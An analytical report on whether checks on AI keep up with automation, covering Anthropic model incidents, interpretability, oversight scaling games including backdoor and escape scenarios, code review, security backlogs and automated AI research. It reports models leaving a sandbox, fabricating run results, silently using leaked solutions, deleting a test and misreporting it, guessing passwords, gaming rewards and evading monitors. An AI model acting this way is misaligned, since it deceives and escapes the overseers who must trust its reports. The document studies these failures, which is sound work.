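Outside evaluators, rather than Anthropic's own tests, caught several recent incidents. In one of thousands of trials run by a partner, Fable 5.1 read files outside the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. Anthropic rates the severity as low because the model hid nothing and altered nothing outside the evaluation. But when the partner searched its older records, it found that Fable 5 had done the same thing earlier and that nobody had checked for it.

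Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after more serious incidents in cybersecurity tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 keeps that rating. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these documents, tentatively agrees that the risk remains low for the newest model. He also complains that such assessments are ultimately based on overall impressions of a lot of data.

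Outsiders have had limited means of checking Anthropic's reasoning. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an independent evaluator, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could not have tested its claims against the underlying data. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms for future reviews.

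### Reading a model's internals

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity, so it could in principle reveal a motive hidden behind good behaviour. Anthropic uses a natural language autoencoder, which turns the model's internal activity at a given word into a plain-language description. An AI investigator then looks for places where the description differs from what the model wrote.

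In one long simulated conversation, Mythos 5.1 supported a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and suggesting they turn to friends and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the tool repeatedly described it as a scored exercise. The model's visible reasoning raised the possibility of a roleplay or a consistency test only briefly, and much later. A judge reading only the transcript could easily have missed how early the suspicion began, and that timing matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know how the model would treat a real user.

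In another session, the model claimed that one of its two game strategies had won decisively in its runs, although it had run nothing. The tool described the passage as a fabricated summary, which suggests that the model was not merely confused. Anthropic had reported something similar in June about Mythos 5. The company's analyses indicated that, while taking some reckless actions, the model was aware that they were transgressive.

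These readings are only clues. Anthropic applied the tool mostly to transcripts its monitoring had already flagged from an early version of Mythos 5.1, so the results don't show how common such states are. A fluent description of internal activity may also be wrong. To check it, researchers need cases where they already know the answer, and they can create some by training a model to have a hidden property. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* takes this approach, using a marker that labels each instance of evaluation awareness. A detector that works on a model trained this way could still fail on one that developed the property without being deliberately trained to.

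### People reviewing AI work at volume

Most of these methods eventually depend on a person reading something, and people tend to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. This tendency, called automation bias, is most likely when there is a lot of output and nearly all of it is right.

Anthropic generated tens of thousands of transcripts for the Mythos 5.1 assessment, and its experts read hundreds of them. If they had read 300 at random and found no failures, they could have ruled out a failure rate above 1%, but they would have had only a 3% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 transcripts. In practice they also relied on AI models to review transcripts, which makes much better use of their time. But people are then unlikely to see a failure that the AI reviewers miss.

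Suppose that one completion in 10,000 contains a serious failure, and that an AI monitor catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless completions (the rates are invented). Out of a million completions, it flags 90 real failures and about 10,000 harmless cases, so about one flag in 112 is a real failure. The people who check the flags would probably read less carefully after the first hundred false alarms.

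In software, Bodkin et al. and He et al. both found that people now comment less relative to the amount of code they review. Comments measure effort rather than accuracy, so neither result shows how many faults reviewers missed. A company could find out by slipping known faults into its reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch.

Agents' own reports make the reviewers' job harder. In one of Zhang's cases, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it failed to convert. The list of changed files showed the deletion, but a reviewer with two minutes would probably read only the agent's summary.

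### Weaker overseers and stronger systems

AI systems might help people judge work that is too long or too difficult for them to check alone, which researchers call scalable oversight. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Earlier experiments found that a judge can become more accurate by interacting with a stronger system.

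Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, compared four kinds of oversight by treating each as a game between an overseer, the Guard, and a system that tries to defeat it, the Houdini. They matched language models of different strengths against each other and gave each one separate Elo ratings for its skill in the two roles. The Guard's expected chance of winning is

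p = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G and E_H are the two players' ratings in the game. A 400-point deficit leaves the weaker player with a 9.1% chance. As a measure of general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which model's answer they prefer. They then estimated how fast skill in each role grows with general ability.

The last column below gives their estimates of how often oversight succeeds when the system's general rating is 400 points above the overseer's.

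| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains from greater ability | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after hearing both | The judge, but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers identify one hidden enemy | Both, the villagers more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | Both, the attacker more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played company | The monitor, but not the escaping AI | 9.4% |

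Success depends on the task. Debate has by far the highest success rate, but at 51.7% it is only slightly better than a judge guessing between two sides. Guessing would do much worse in some of the other games, so the percentages partly reflect the rules. How success changes with the players' ability may be more informative than the success rate itself. In Debate, a better judge does better but a better debater doesn't, so improving the judge should help. In Backdoor Code, progress favours the attacker.

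The coding result is less alarming when examined in detail. To succeed, a backdoor has to pass the program's ordinary tests, give a wrong output on an input the attacker chooses, and escape the Guard's notice. Stronger models won more often because they were better at meeting the first two requirements. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models. But the programs were short, and Engels and colleagues point out that real attacks can spread across many files.

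Results also varied within debate, where judges improved with ability on three sets of questions but hardly at all on a fourth. A method that works for one kind of question can therefore fail on another. None of the games resembles a medical diagnosis or a credit decision, and the models date from early 2025 or before. The experiments are good evidence that oversight works better for some tasks than others, but they aren't enough to rank whole fields.

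Engels and colleagues also ask whether a chain of overseers could bridge a large gap in ability, with each trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If an overseer and a system of equal ability are evenly matched, crossing a 400-point gap succeeds 9.1% of the time in one step and 5.8% in two steps of 200 points. If the task gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, crossing the same gap succeeds 50% of the time in one step, 58% in two and 52% in four. Chains therefore help only when the task already favours the overseer, and too many steps make them less likely to succeed. In all four games, success rates fall further as the system gets stronger.

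Anthropic ran into a version of this problem when training Mythos 5.1. It later found that around half of the simulated computer tasks it had used rewarded cheating or left an opening for it. Anthropic had checked the tasks beforehand, but partly with older models that weren't capable enough to find the tricks Mythos 5.1 found. It has since found that weaker models catch more of these flaws when they get much more computing time and better instructions. An overseer can evidently make up for some of its disadvantage with effort, though this example doesn't show how much.

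Developers can also limit what an untrusted system can access and do. This reduces the harm it could cause but doesn't show that it is aligned.

### Does alignment belong to the model or to the field?

A bank, a hospital and a law firm may all use the same model, and whether it pursues what people intend is largely a property of the model. If interpretability could reliably show what a model was trying to do, every field using that model would gain evidence about its alignment at the same time. The lag at the fourth level would then shrink in every field, so the order in which AI took over different kinds of work would matter much less.

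Some evidence supports this hope. A small share of Mythos 5.1's training tasks showed a login screen without providing a password, and so rewarded the model for guessing. Anthropic tested its production models on computer tasks that had not shown this problem in training, and all of them guessed at passwords in every run. If a habit from a few training tasks can spread this widely, a correction might spread too. Honesty has also improved across releases. In a fixed set of training environments, the share of episodes in which a model's final report clearly contradicted what it had done fell from 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

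However, the same model can behave very differently in other situations. When Anthropic left the solution to a coding task in the files, Mythos 5.1 used it 70.1% of the time without telling the user, which nobody could have predicted from a rate of 0.18%.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour generally, from context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in certain situations. The company argues that it is very unlikely to have missed severe pervasive misalignment. For context-dependent misalignment, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. A general assessment is least reliable for context-dependent misalignment, which could affect one field and not others.

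Tests also work better in some fields than in others. According to Li and colleagues, an earlier benchmark found that models recognised tests with AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall but 0.95 when working as agents, so tests of agents may be the easiest to recognise. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 mentioned being graded in most long coding episodes at the start of training, but in only about 5% of alignment-related episodes at the end.

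A customer who chooses Fable 5.1 may be using more than one model, because its filters pass some sensitive requests to older models. In one set of security tests, this happened in roughly half of the coding runs but in under 10% of those where the model operated a computer or used other tools. When Anthropic repeated its audit with the filters on, the combined system scored slightly worse than the model alone. A programmer and an office worker who both use Fable 5.1 may therefore rely on different mixtures of models, with different records.

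A model's opportunities to do harm also vary with its capabilities and the job it is given. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as calling the model its best-aligned so far and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model gets more authority and can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. By the same logic, running a power station requires much stronger evidence of a model's alignment than drafting letters does, even if the model's motives are the same in both jobs.

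Even with perfect evidence that a system is aligned, each field would still have to test it for mistakes, because an aligned system can be wrong. A hospital, for example, would still have to measure how often the system misreads a scan.

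## Are software and office work checked as fast as they are automated?

AI is automating software faster than almost any other field, and software also has some of the best checks. Programmers had been testing and reviewing each other's code for decades before language models could write any. Software is therefore where we should most expect the order of automation to match the order in which alignment can be verified.

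In September 2026, Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026). The figure comes from the document Anthropic filed ahead of its stock market listing, which LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) also covers. AI writes a smaller share of the code at other companies. In late 2025, Alphabet, Google's parent company, put the AI-written share of its code at nearly half.

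Anthropic's engineers were also contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, though that doesn't make them 45 times as productive. The Decoder reports that when the increase was eightfold, Anthropic said it overstated the real gain in productivity, and the median estimate in a staff survey was fourfold. But unnecessary code takes as long to read as useful code, so the amount of checking depends on how much code there is.

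### What tests, review and proof establish

Suppose a hospital program calculates a drug dose at two milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A test runs the program on a chosen weight and compares the result with a known answer, such as 20 milligrams for a 10-kilogram child. A hundred tests show that the program is right for a hundred weights. If the program is wrong only above 150 kilograms, it will pass every test unless someone tries a weight that high.

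A good code reviewer may notice that the program sets no maximum dose, even though no test requires one. How much a reviewer catches depends on how carefully they read the code and how well they know the rest of the system.

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. It has required too much labor for most software. In 2009, a team in Australia finished a proof for about 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, after roughly 20 person-years of work. AI systems that can write long proofs in Lean should greatly reduce that labor. The seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and any such proof covers only what is in the specification.

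A fault can pass all three checks if it comes from an assumption nobody wrote down. Suppose the hospital's admissions system sends weights in pounds. Every test uses kilograms, the reviewer sees the right formula, and the proof shows that the program always doubles the number it receives. The admissions system sends 22 for the 10-kilogram child, and the child gets 44 milligrams instead of 20.

### Code that passes its tests

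METR (2026) measured how often maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, would reject AI-written code that passes automated tests. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who had written each one. The patches were for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, in which automated tests grade each solution. Most of the patches had passed the tests, but the maintainers would have refused to merge roughly half of the ones that passed.

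That figure is adjusted for disagreement among reviewers. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore scores models against 68% rather than 100%, so a model gets 50% if maintainers approve 34% of its patches. Human review is evidently noisy too, although the maintainers thought most of the human patches were close to ready.

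Some of the rejected AI patches were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others didn't fix the problem or broke another part of the program, which is more worrying because they had passed the tests. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the results are better evidence about what tests miss than about how well AI codes now.

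Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to check one specific change, so a different but correct solution may fail them. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked.

Security flaws often pass ordinary tests too. In 2025, the security company Veracode tested more than 100 models on 80 coding tasks, each with a safe and an unsafe solution, and 45% of the results contained a known type of flaw. That December, the code review company CodeRabbit compared 470 open-source pull requests and found about 1.7 times as many problems in those written with AI. Both companies sell products that look for such faults. Veracode also chose tasks prone to them, so 45% is not the rate in everyday work.

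Code quality has improved since then. Anthropic, quoted in The Decoder, says Claude's code was somewhat worse than its engineers' code in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026. But the number of changes has grown much faster than their quality. The repository that holds most of Anthropic's code received about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. If the fault rate stayed the same, the number of faults would also have risen about twelvefold.

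### Reviewing 30,000 changes a day

If one person could review 50 changes a day, Anthropic would have needed 50 full-time reviewers in May and 600 in September. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how one team there divides the work between AI agents and people. Claude tests each change and a second agent reviews it before anyone else sees it. More agents then look for bugs, others vote on whether each finding is real, and a separate review covers security. The number of people who must approve the change, from zero to two, depends on a classifier's estimate of its risk, though some parts of the code always need a person. Anthropic's staff use the new version before the public does.

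The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who may be the author, without any rise in faults. Between June and September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. This is a good result, and the team did try to measure reliability. But if the changes exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the number of undone changes still rose by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). As in He and colleagues' study, counting undone changes also misses faults that nobody has noticed yet.

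Intercom, which makes customer service software, has similar results. According to ZURB, changes that AI approves at Intercom ship five times faster than those that people approve, and the company undoes fewer of them. But Intercom uses a risk score to decide who reviews each change, so the AI probably gets the easier ones. Suppose the company has to undo 1% of easy changes and 4% of hard ones, regardless of who reviews them. If the AI reviews the easy changes and people review the hard ones, the company will undo changes that people approved four times as often, even though the AI is no better at reviewing.

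A more direct test is to see how many known faults an AI reviewer catches. When Anthropic tried this with the bugs behind past incidents on its website, the reviewer caught about a third of them, The Decoder reports. The checks in place at the time had missed them all, so the reviewer was an improvement, but it would still have missed about two-thirds.

AI review is also more thorough than the hurried human review it often replaces. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says that many changes were getting "skims rather than deep reads". The share receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced automated review. More comments don't necessarily mean fewer faults, especially when the same model writes and reviews the code. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who warns of false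 confidence when both systems share the same assumptions. In the dose example, a reviewer that also assumed kilograms would miss the error.

People have meanwhile been giving up some of the work of approving code changes. When Claude was writing about 80% of the code, Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* described engineers as still "owning final approval". Wang's system requires no human approval for changes at one level of risk. In November, Anthropic released a product that reviews, fixes and approves changes under rules the customer sets, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Claude Ship* (2026), so other companies can now adopt much the same arrangement.

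Reviewing code also helps programmers understand it, which matters most when something breaks. An Anthropic manager told O'Reilly that engineers still had to understand every line an agent wrote, at least for now. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that by October, the Claude Code team was saying that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code. One change had gone through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, so a person who joined at the end would have had a lot to catch up on.

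The automated checks are under strain too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the company's automated test jobs increased 25-fold in six months. The service that chooses which tests to run needed three patches before the company found a lasting solution. If that service wrongly leaves out a test, a faulty change can pass every test that runs.

### The backlog of security flaws

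AI can also check code that people wrote, but it has sped up finding flaws without speeding up the next stage of checking. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find and fix flaws in important software with its strongest models. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark, language models found under 20% of flaws in early 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

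The table tracks the flaws Anthropic has found in open-source software. The November figures come from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026). Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserves the May numbers of reports and patches, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the May number of candidates.

| Stage | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average increase per day |
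|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | about 91 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | about 21 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 | about 3 |

Security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the candidates by November, and Anthropic says it is "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate them. The number of flaws that maintainers know about but haven't patched rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460, though some of these flaws were reported recently and patches take time.

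Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck is more critical. He counted 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). His total of 5,083 reports almost matches Anthropic's 5,087, so the disagreement is about the fixes. The ledger gives a flaw's details only after its disclosure window closes, which may explain why it shows fewer fixes than the dashboard. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the two sets of figures and concluded that the criticism is partly right and partly based on a misreading of Anthropic's numbers. By either count, maintainers have fixed at most one reported flaw in eight.

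Reviewers also disagree about how many of the flaws are real. The security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to decide on nine. The results differ partly because the firms count a real bug as valid even if the maintainer sees no security risk in it. Another reason is that Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an outside review, so the 94.2% figure is weak evidence about those.

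Much of the backlog may matter little. VulnCheck has attributed 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knows of attacks using only two. Fixing also goes faster where a company owns the code and pays people to repair it. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times the usual number of patches. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). But volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that these companies rely on, and they don't have more time to fix bugs when reports arrive faster.

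### Customer service and clerical work

In customer service and clerical work, most mistakes are small and someone soon has a reason to notice them. A customer who gets the wrong parcel complains, and the shop sends another. Bookkeepers compare records that should agree, such as invoices and bank statements, and look into any difference. These output checks take little effort and are much older than AI.

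Complaints reveal only some kinds of error, though. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because the airline's chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. He found out when the airline refused his claim. If the chatbot had wrongly told him there was no discount, he would probably never have known.

Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions a month and gets 3% of them wrong. If customers notice half of the errors and complain about a fifth of those they notice, the company receives 3,000 complaints and may conclude that the error rate is 0.3%. If someone checked 1,000 randomly chosen answers, the company would know the true rate to within about one percentage point. Companies can afford to measure reliability here, so one that doesn't has usually chosen not to pay for it.

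US states already check some clerical work by re-examining a random sample of food benefit cases each month. According to results published in 2025, payment errors amounted to 10.9% of the value of benefits in the previous fiscal year. Human caseworkers using conventional software processed most of those cases. If AI took over the processing, the same monthly checks would show whether it did better or worse.

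Most published error rates for AI agents come from tests. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a Salesforce study, tested agents on realistic sales and service tasks using invented company data. Leading agents completed about 58% of tasks when they had all the information at the start, but only about 35% when they had to get some of it through conversation. They also showed almost no awareness of which information was confidential. Today's agents are much better than those of early 2025, and a failed test isn't always a harmful error, since an agent in actual use can pass a difficult case to a person.

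Large errors are more serious, but size alone doesn't make them harder to detect. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Citigroup had credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Two employees missed the mistake, but a third noticed within 90 minutes that the bank's balances looked wrong, and no money left the bank.

Errors can last far longer when an organisation trusts the record more than the people who dispute it. Britain's Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon in 1999, and faults in it made money appear to be missing from local branches. Branch managers noticed immediately and complained. The Post Office treated the computer's figures as correct, and courts convicted more than 900 people, many of them largely on that evidence. Horizon didn't use AI, but the same thing could happen wherever AI keeps the accounts and nobody has an independent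 record to check them against.

An AI system's errors can also all fall on the same people. Fifty clerks who each get 1% of invoices wrong tend to spread their mistakes across many suppliers. An AI system that gets only 0.5% wrong might make all its mistakes on one supplier's invoices and underpay it every month, which could bankrupt a small business. But AI can also help check payments. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had broken into a customer's email account.

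### When software runs a hospital

Software errors can do serious harm, although programmers can usually undo a bad change to something like a button on a shopping website. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted hospitals, banks and airlines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little over an hour, but many of the computers then needed repair by hand. The update had passed an automated check because the checker had a bug.

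The stakes depend on where the code runs, which its author may not know. Anthropic's list of published flaws includes one in DHIS2, which many countries' health ministries use for their records, and one in open62541, which industrial machines use to communicate. It also includes a critical flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts connections for a large part of the internet. A flaw in a shared component like OpenSSL can affect a bank, a hospital and a power company on the same day, so a verification lag there should count for far more than one on a shopping website.

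The table compares the level of verification that each kind of work needs with the level it had reached by late 2026.

| Work | Level needed | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Routine software | Reliability measurement | Output checks everywhere, and partial reliability measurement at a few companies |
| Shared or critical software | Rare-failure bound, plus alignment evidence where agents can release changes themselves | Output checks, with proofs for a few small components |
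| Customer service | Reliability measurement | Mostly complaints, with sampling where companies pay for it |
| Clerical records | Output checks, and reliability measurement for large volumes | Both, where independent records exist |
| Bulk payments | Rare-failure bound | Output checks and limited reliability measurement |

Routine software and clerical records had output checks before they were automated, so the lag for those checks is negative. For critical software, the lag is positive and still growing. Agents now write, review and sometimes approve code, and some agents in Zhang's study evaded monitoring. A change can pass every test and still do something its author concealed, so tests don't solve this problem. Risk-based approval helps only if the classifier has information about how the code will be used. In open-source software, a change to a small library may look harmless to every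 reviewer even though a hospital depends on that library.

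## Can AI research be automated before alignment research can be checked?

AI companies check much of their research code with the same tests and reviews as other software. But they use this code to build the next AI system, so automating AI research could speed up automation in every other field and leave less time to develop checks in those fields.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2026 a medical task is ten years of AI research away from automation. Checking it would take four years of research on methods and then four years of following patients. At the present pace, the checks are ready in 2034 and AI takes over the task in 2036, a lag of −2 years. If AI makes all research four times as fast, AI takes over the task in mid-2028. The research on methods then takes one year, but following the patients still takes four, so the checks aren't ready until 2031. The task runs unchecked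 for two and a half years, a lag of +2.5 years, even though research on the checks sped up as much as research on automation.

Flaws can also pass from one AI system to the next. In full recursive self-improvement, AI systems would build their own successors without people. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes Anthropic's warning that rare cases of misalignment could then compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". An AI system that does AI research might train a hidden flaw into every later model, while a lending model that misjudges applicants harms only one bank's customers. The catastrophic version of the worry therefore depends more on AI research than on any other field.

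### How much AI research AI already does

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026).

The term "leads" comes from a scale of 0 to 5 in Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI leads, which means it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. At level 5, it needs little or no human involvement. By August, over 90% of Anthropic's work had reached level 3 or higher, and none had reached level 5.

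IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to its work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026 and organised them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI contribution.

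So Claude estimated how much of the work it does itself, and bias in its judgement could affect the result. Epoch AI calls its own ratings on this scale "quite subjective", and warns that future AI systems may make progress in ways that a list of human research tasks would miss. The rise from under 1% to 26% is too large to be mostly noise, but the exact figure deserves little weight. The figure also doesn't measure how good the work was. At level 4, people's main remaining job is checking, so they have more to check as this share rises.

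Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August, according to company figures reported by IT之家. A monitor that inspects actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000 in the month. A second system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly the 50 most urgent go to a person. People read only one flagged transcript in 2,000 by this route, so whether they see the worst cases depends almost entirely on how well the system ranks them.

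In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor such figures. A small team from METR has already spent 11 weeks investigating, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration.

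The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the rest because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it redacted this information because it could help other developers move faster.

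Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for dramatic acceleration at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's findings that the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and a warning that arrives months late is much less useful when the pace of research is doubling.

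Staff surveys are a poor substitute for such an investigation, partly because researchers disagree about how much overall progress speeds up when workers become more productive. Anthropic once estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. If the observed gain was fourfold, Anthropic's estimate implies that workers would have to become about 40 times as productive to double progress, while Redwood Research guesses about five times.

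OpenAI uses a different milestone. It announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set priorities, judge ideas and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Both companies therefore describe AI doing much of the work while people make the decisions, though their measures can't be converted into each other.

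### Why alignment research is harder to score

Researchers can measure progress in basic model training very precisely. A language model predicts each next word (strictly, each fragment of text), and its loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pₜ

where pₜ is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next and N is the number of words. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 2.08. If a new version gives each one 1/7, the loss falls to 1.95, and anyone with the model and the text can confirm the improvement.

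OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies use this number to control their pace. Each company would stop at a common limit, based on loss and other measurements, until it reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his company's loss curve. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also sees drawbacks to using loss as a limit, including that it leaves out whatever a model learns later through reinforcement learning. A bigger gap in the proposal is that no measure of how well people understand a model is nearly as precise as loss.

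The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains this difference by how people judge research. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes three kinds.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A clear metric improves | Lowering the rate at which a model cheats on tasks |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether weak supervision can bring out a stronger model's abilities |
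| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Deciding whether a case for a system's safety holds up |

Capabilities research involves a lot of the first kind of work and some of the second. Alignment research involves all three, and Carlsmith thinks people judge the third, conceptual research, much less reliably, since experts in fields such as philosophy and futurism keep disagreeing. He classifies research by how it can be tested, not by how hard the thinking is. He counts Einstein's relativity as normal science, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because physicists could test its predictions.

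Even when alignment can be measured, a model's score can improve without the model becoming better aligned. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model not to express bad intentions in its visible reasoning. The model stopped expressing them but kept cheating. Similarly, a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better only in tests.

A second argument is that running the test can be dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, starts from a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient tests it directly but may kill the patient. Testing it on cells in a dish avoids that risk, but the result may not carry over to people.

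A developer training an AI to make money can gradually accept more risk in exchange for more direct feedback. The developer might first reward the AI for the value of a pretend trading account, then a real account, and finally a whole company. Each step adds financial and legal risk, but the developer can usually survive a failure. Capabilities research gets similar feedback, since a good idea eventually improves benchmark scores.

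Suppose an automated researcher proposes a method for aligning a system far more capable than people. The direct test is to build the system and see whether it causes a catastrophe, but no one could safely repeat that test. Asking experts to judge the proposal is safe, but it rewards proposals that look good, whether or not they would work. If no test lies between these two, automated alignment research could fall behind other AI research even if the alignment problem is solvable.

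The argument depends on how much researchers can learn about much stronger models from experiments on today's. If capability grows in small steps, they can test a method on one generation and expect roughly the same result in the next. A reader of the note makes this point and observes that progress has so far been fast but continuous. Many of today's failures are also survivable, so researchers can learn from them directly. The argument is therefore weak for current models and strongest for the first model that could do irreversible harm.

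According to the note, alignment research can advance more slowly than capabilities research, as long as it solves alignment for each level of capability before that level arrives. A long head start could make up for slow progress, but nobody has a good measure of how much of the problem remains.

Capabilities are becoming harder to score as well. Anthropic reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that research abilities in general were getting harder to measure. This narrows the asymmetry somewhat, though developers can keep training on loss and on many easily scored tasks after the public benchmarks stop being useful.

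### Will the market improve the checks?

Carlsmith takes some comfort in alignment researchers not being the only people who need better ways to judge AI's work. A drug company needs to know whether an AI's idea for a cancer treatment is any good, and an AI company needs to know whether its automated researchers are cheating. Poor checks slow down capabilities research too. Firms therefore have a strong financial reason to improve them, and alignment researchers could use the results.

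But Carlsmith gives three reasons not to take too much comfort from this. Mistakes elsewhere often do less harm, since a company can repeat a failed training run but may not get a second chance after relying on a flawed safety case. The improvements may also come too late, because AI companies might automate their own research first and turn to biology only when their systems are much more powerful and more likely to deceive people. Finally, conceptual alignment research often lacks the kind of experiments that settle many disputes in biology.

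We think this gives reason for optimism about measuring reliability, but much less about getting evidence of alignment. A drug company will pay to find out how often its AI is wrong, but it has less reason to pay for evidence about what the AI would do if it could take over the company's computers, especially if most of the harm would fall on others.

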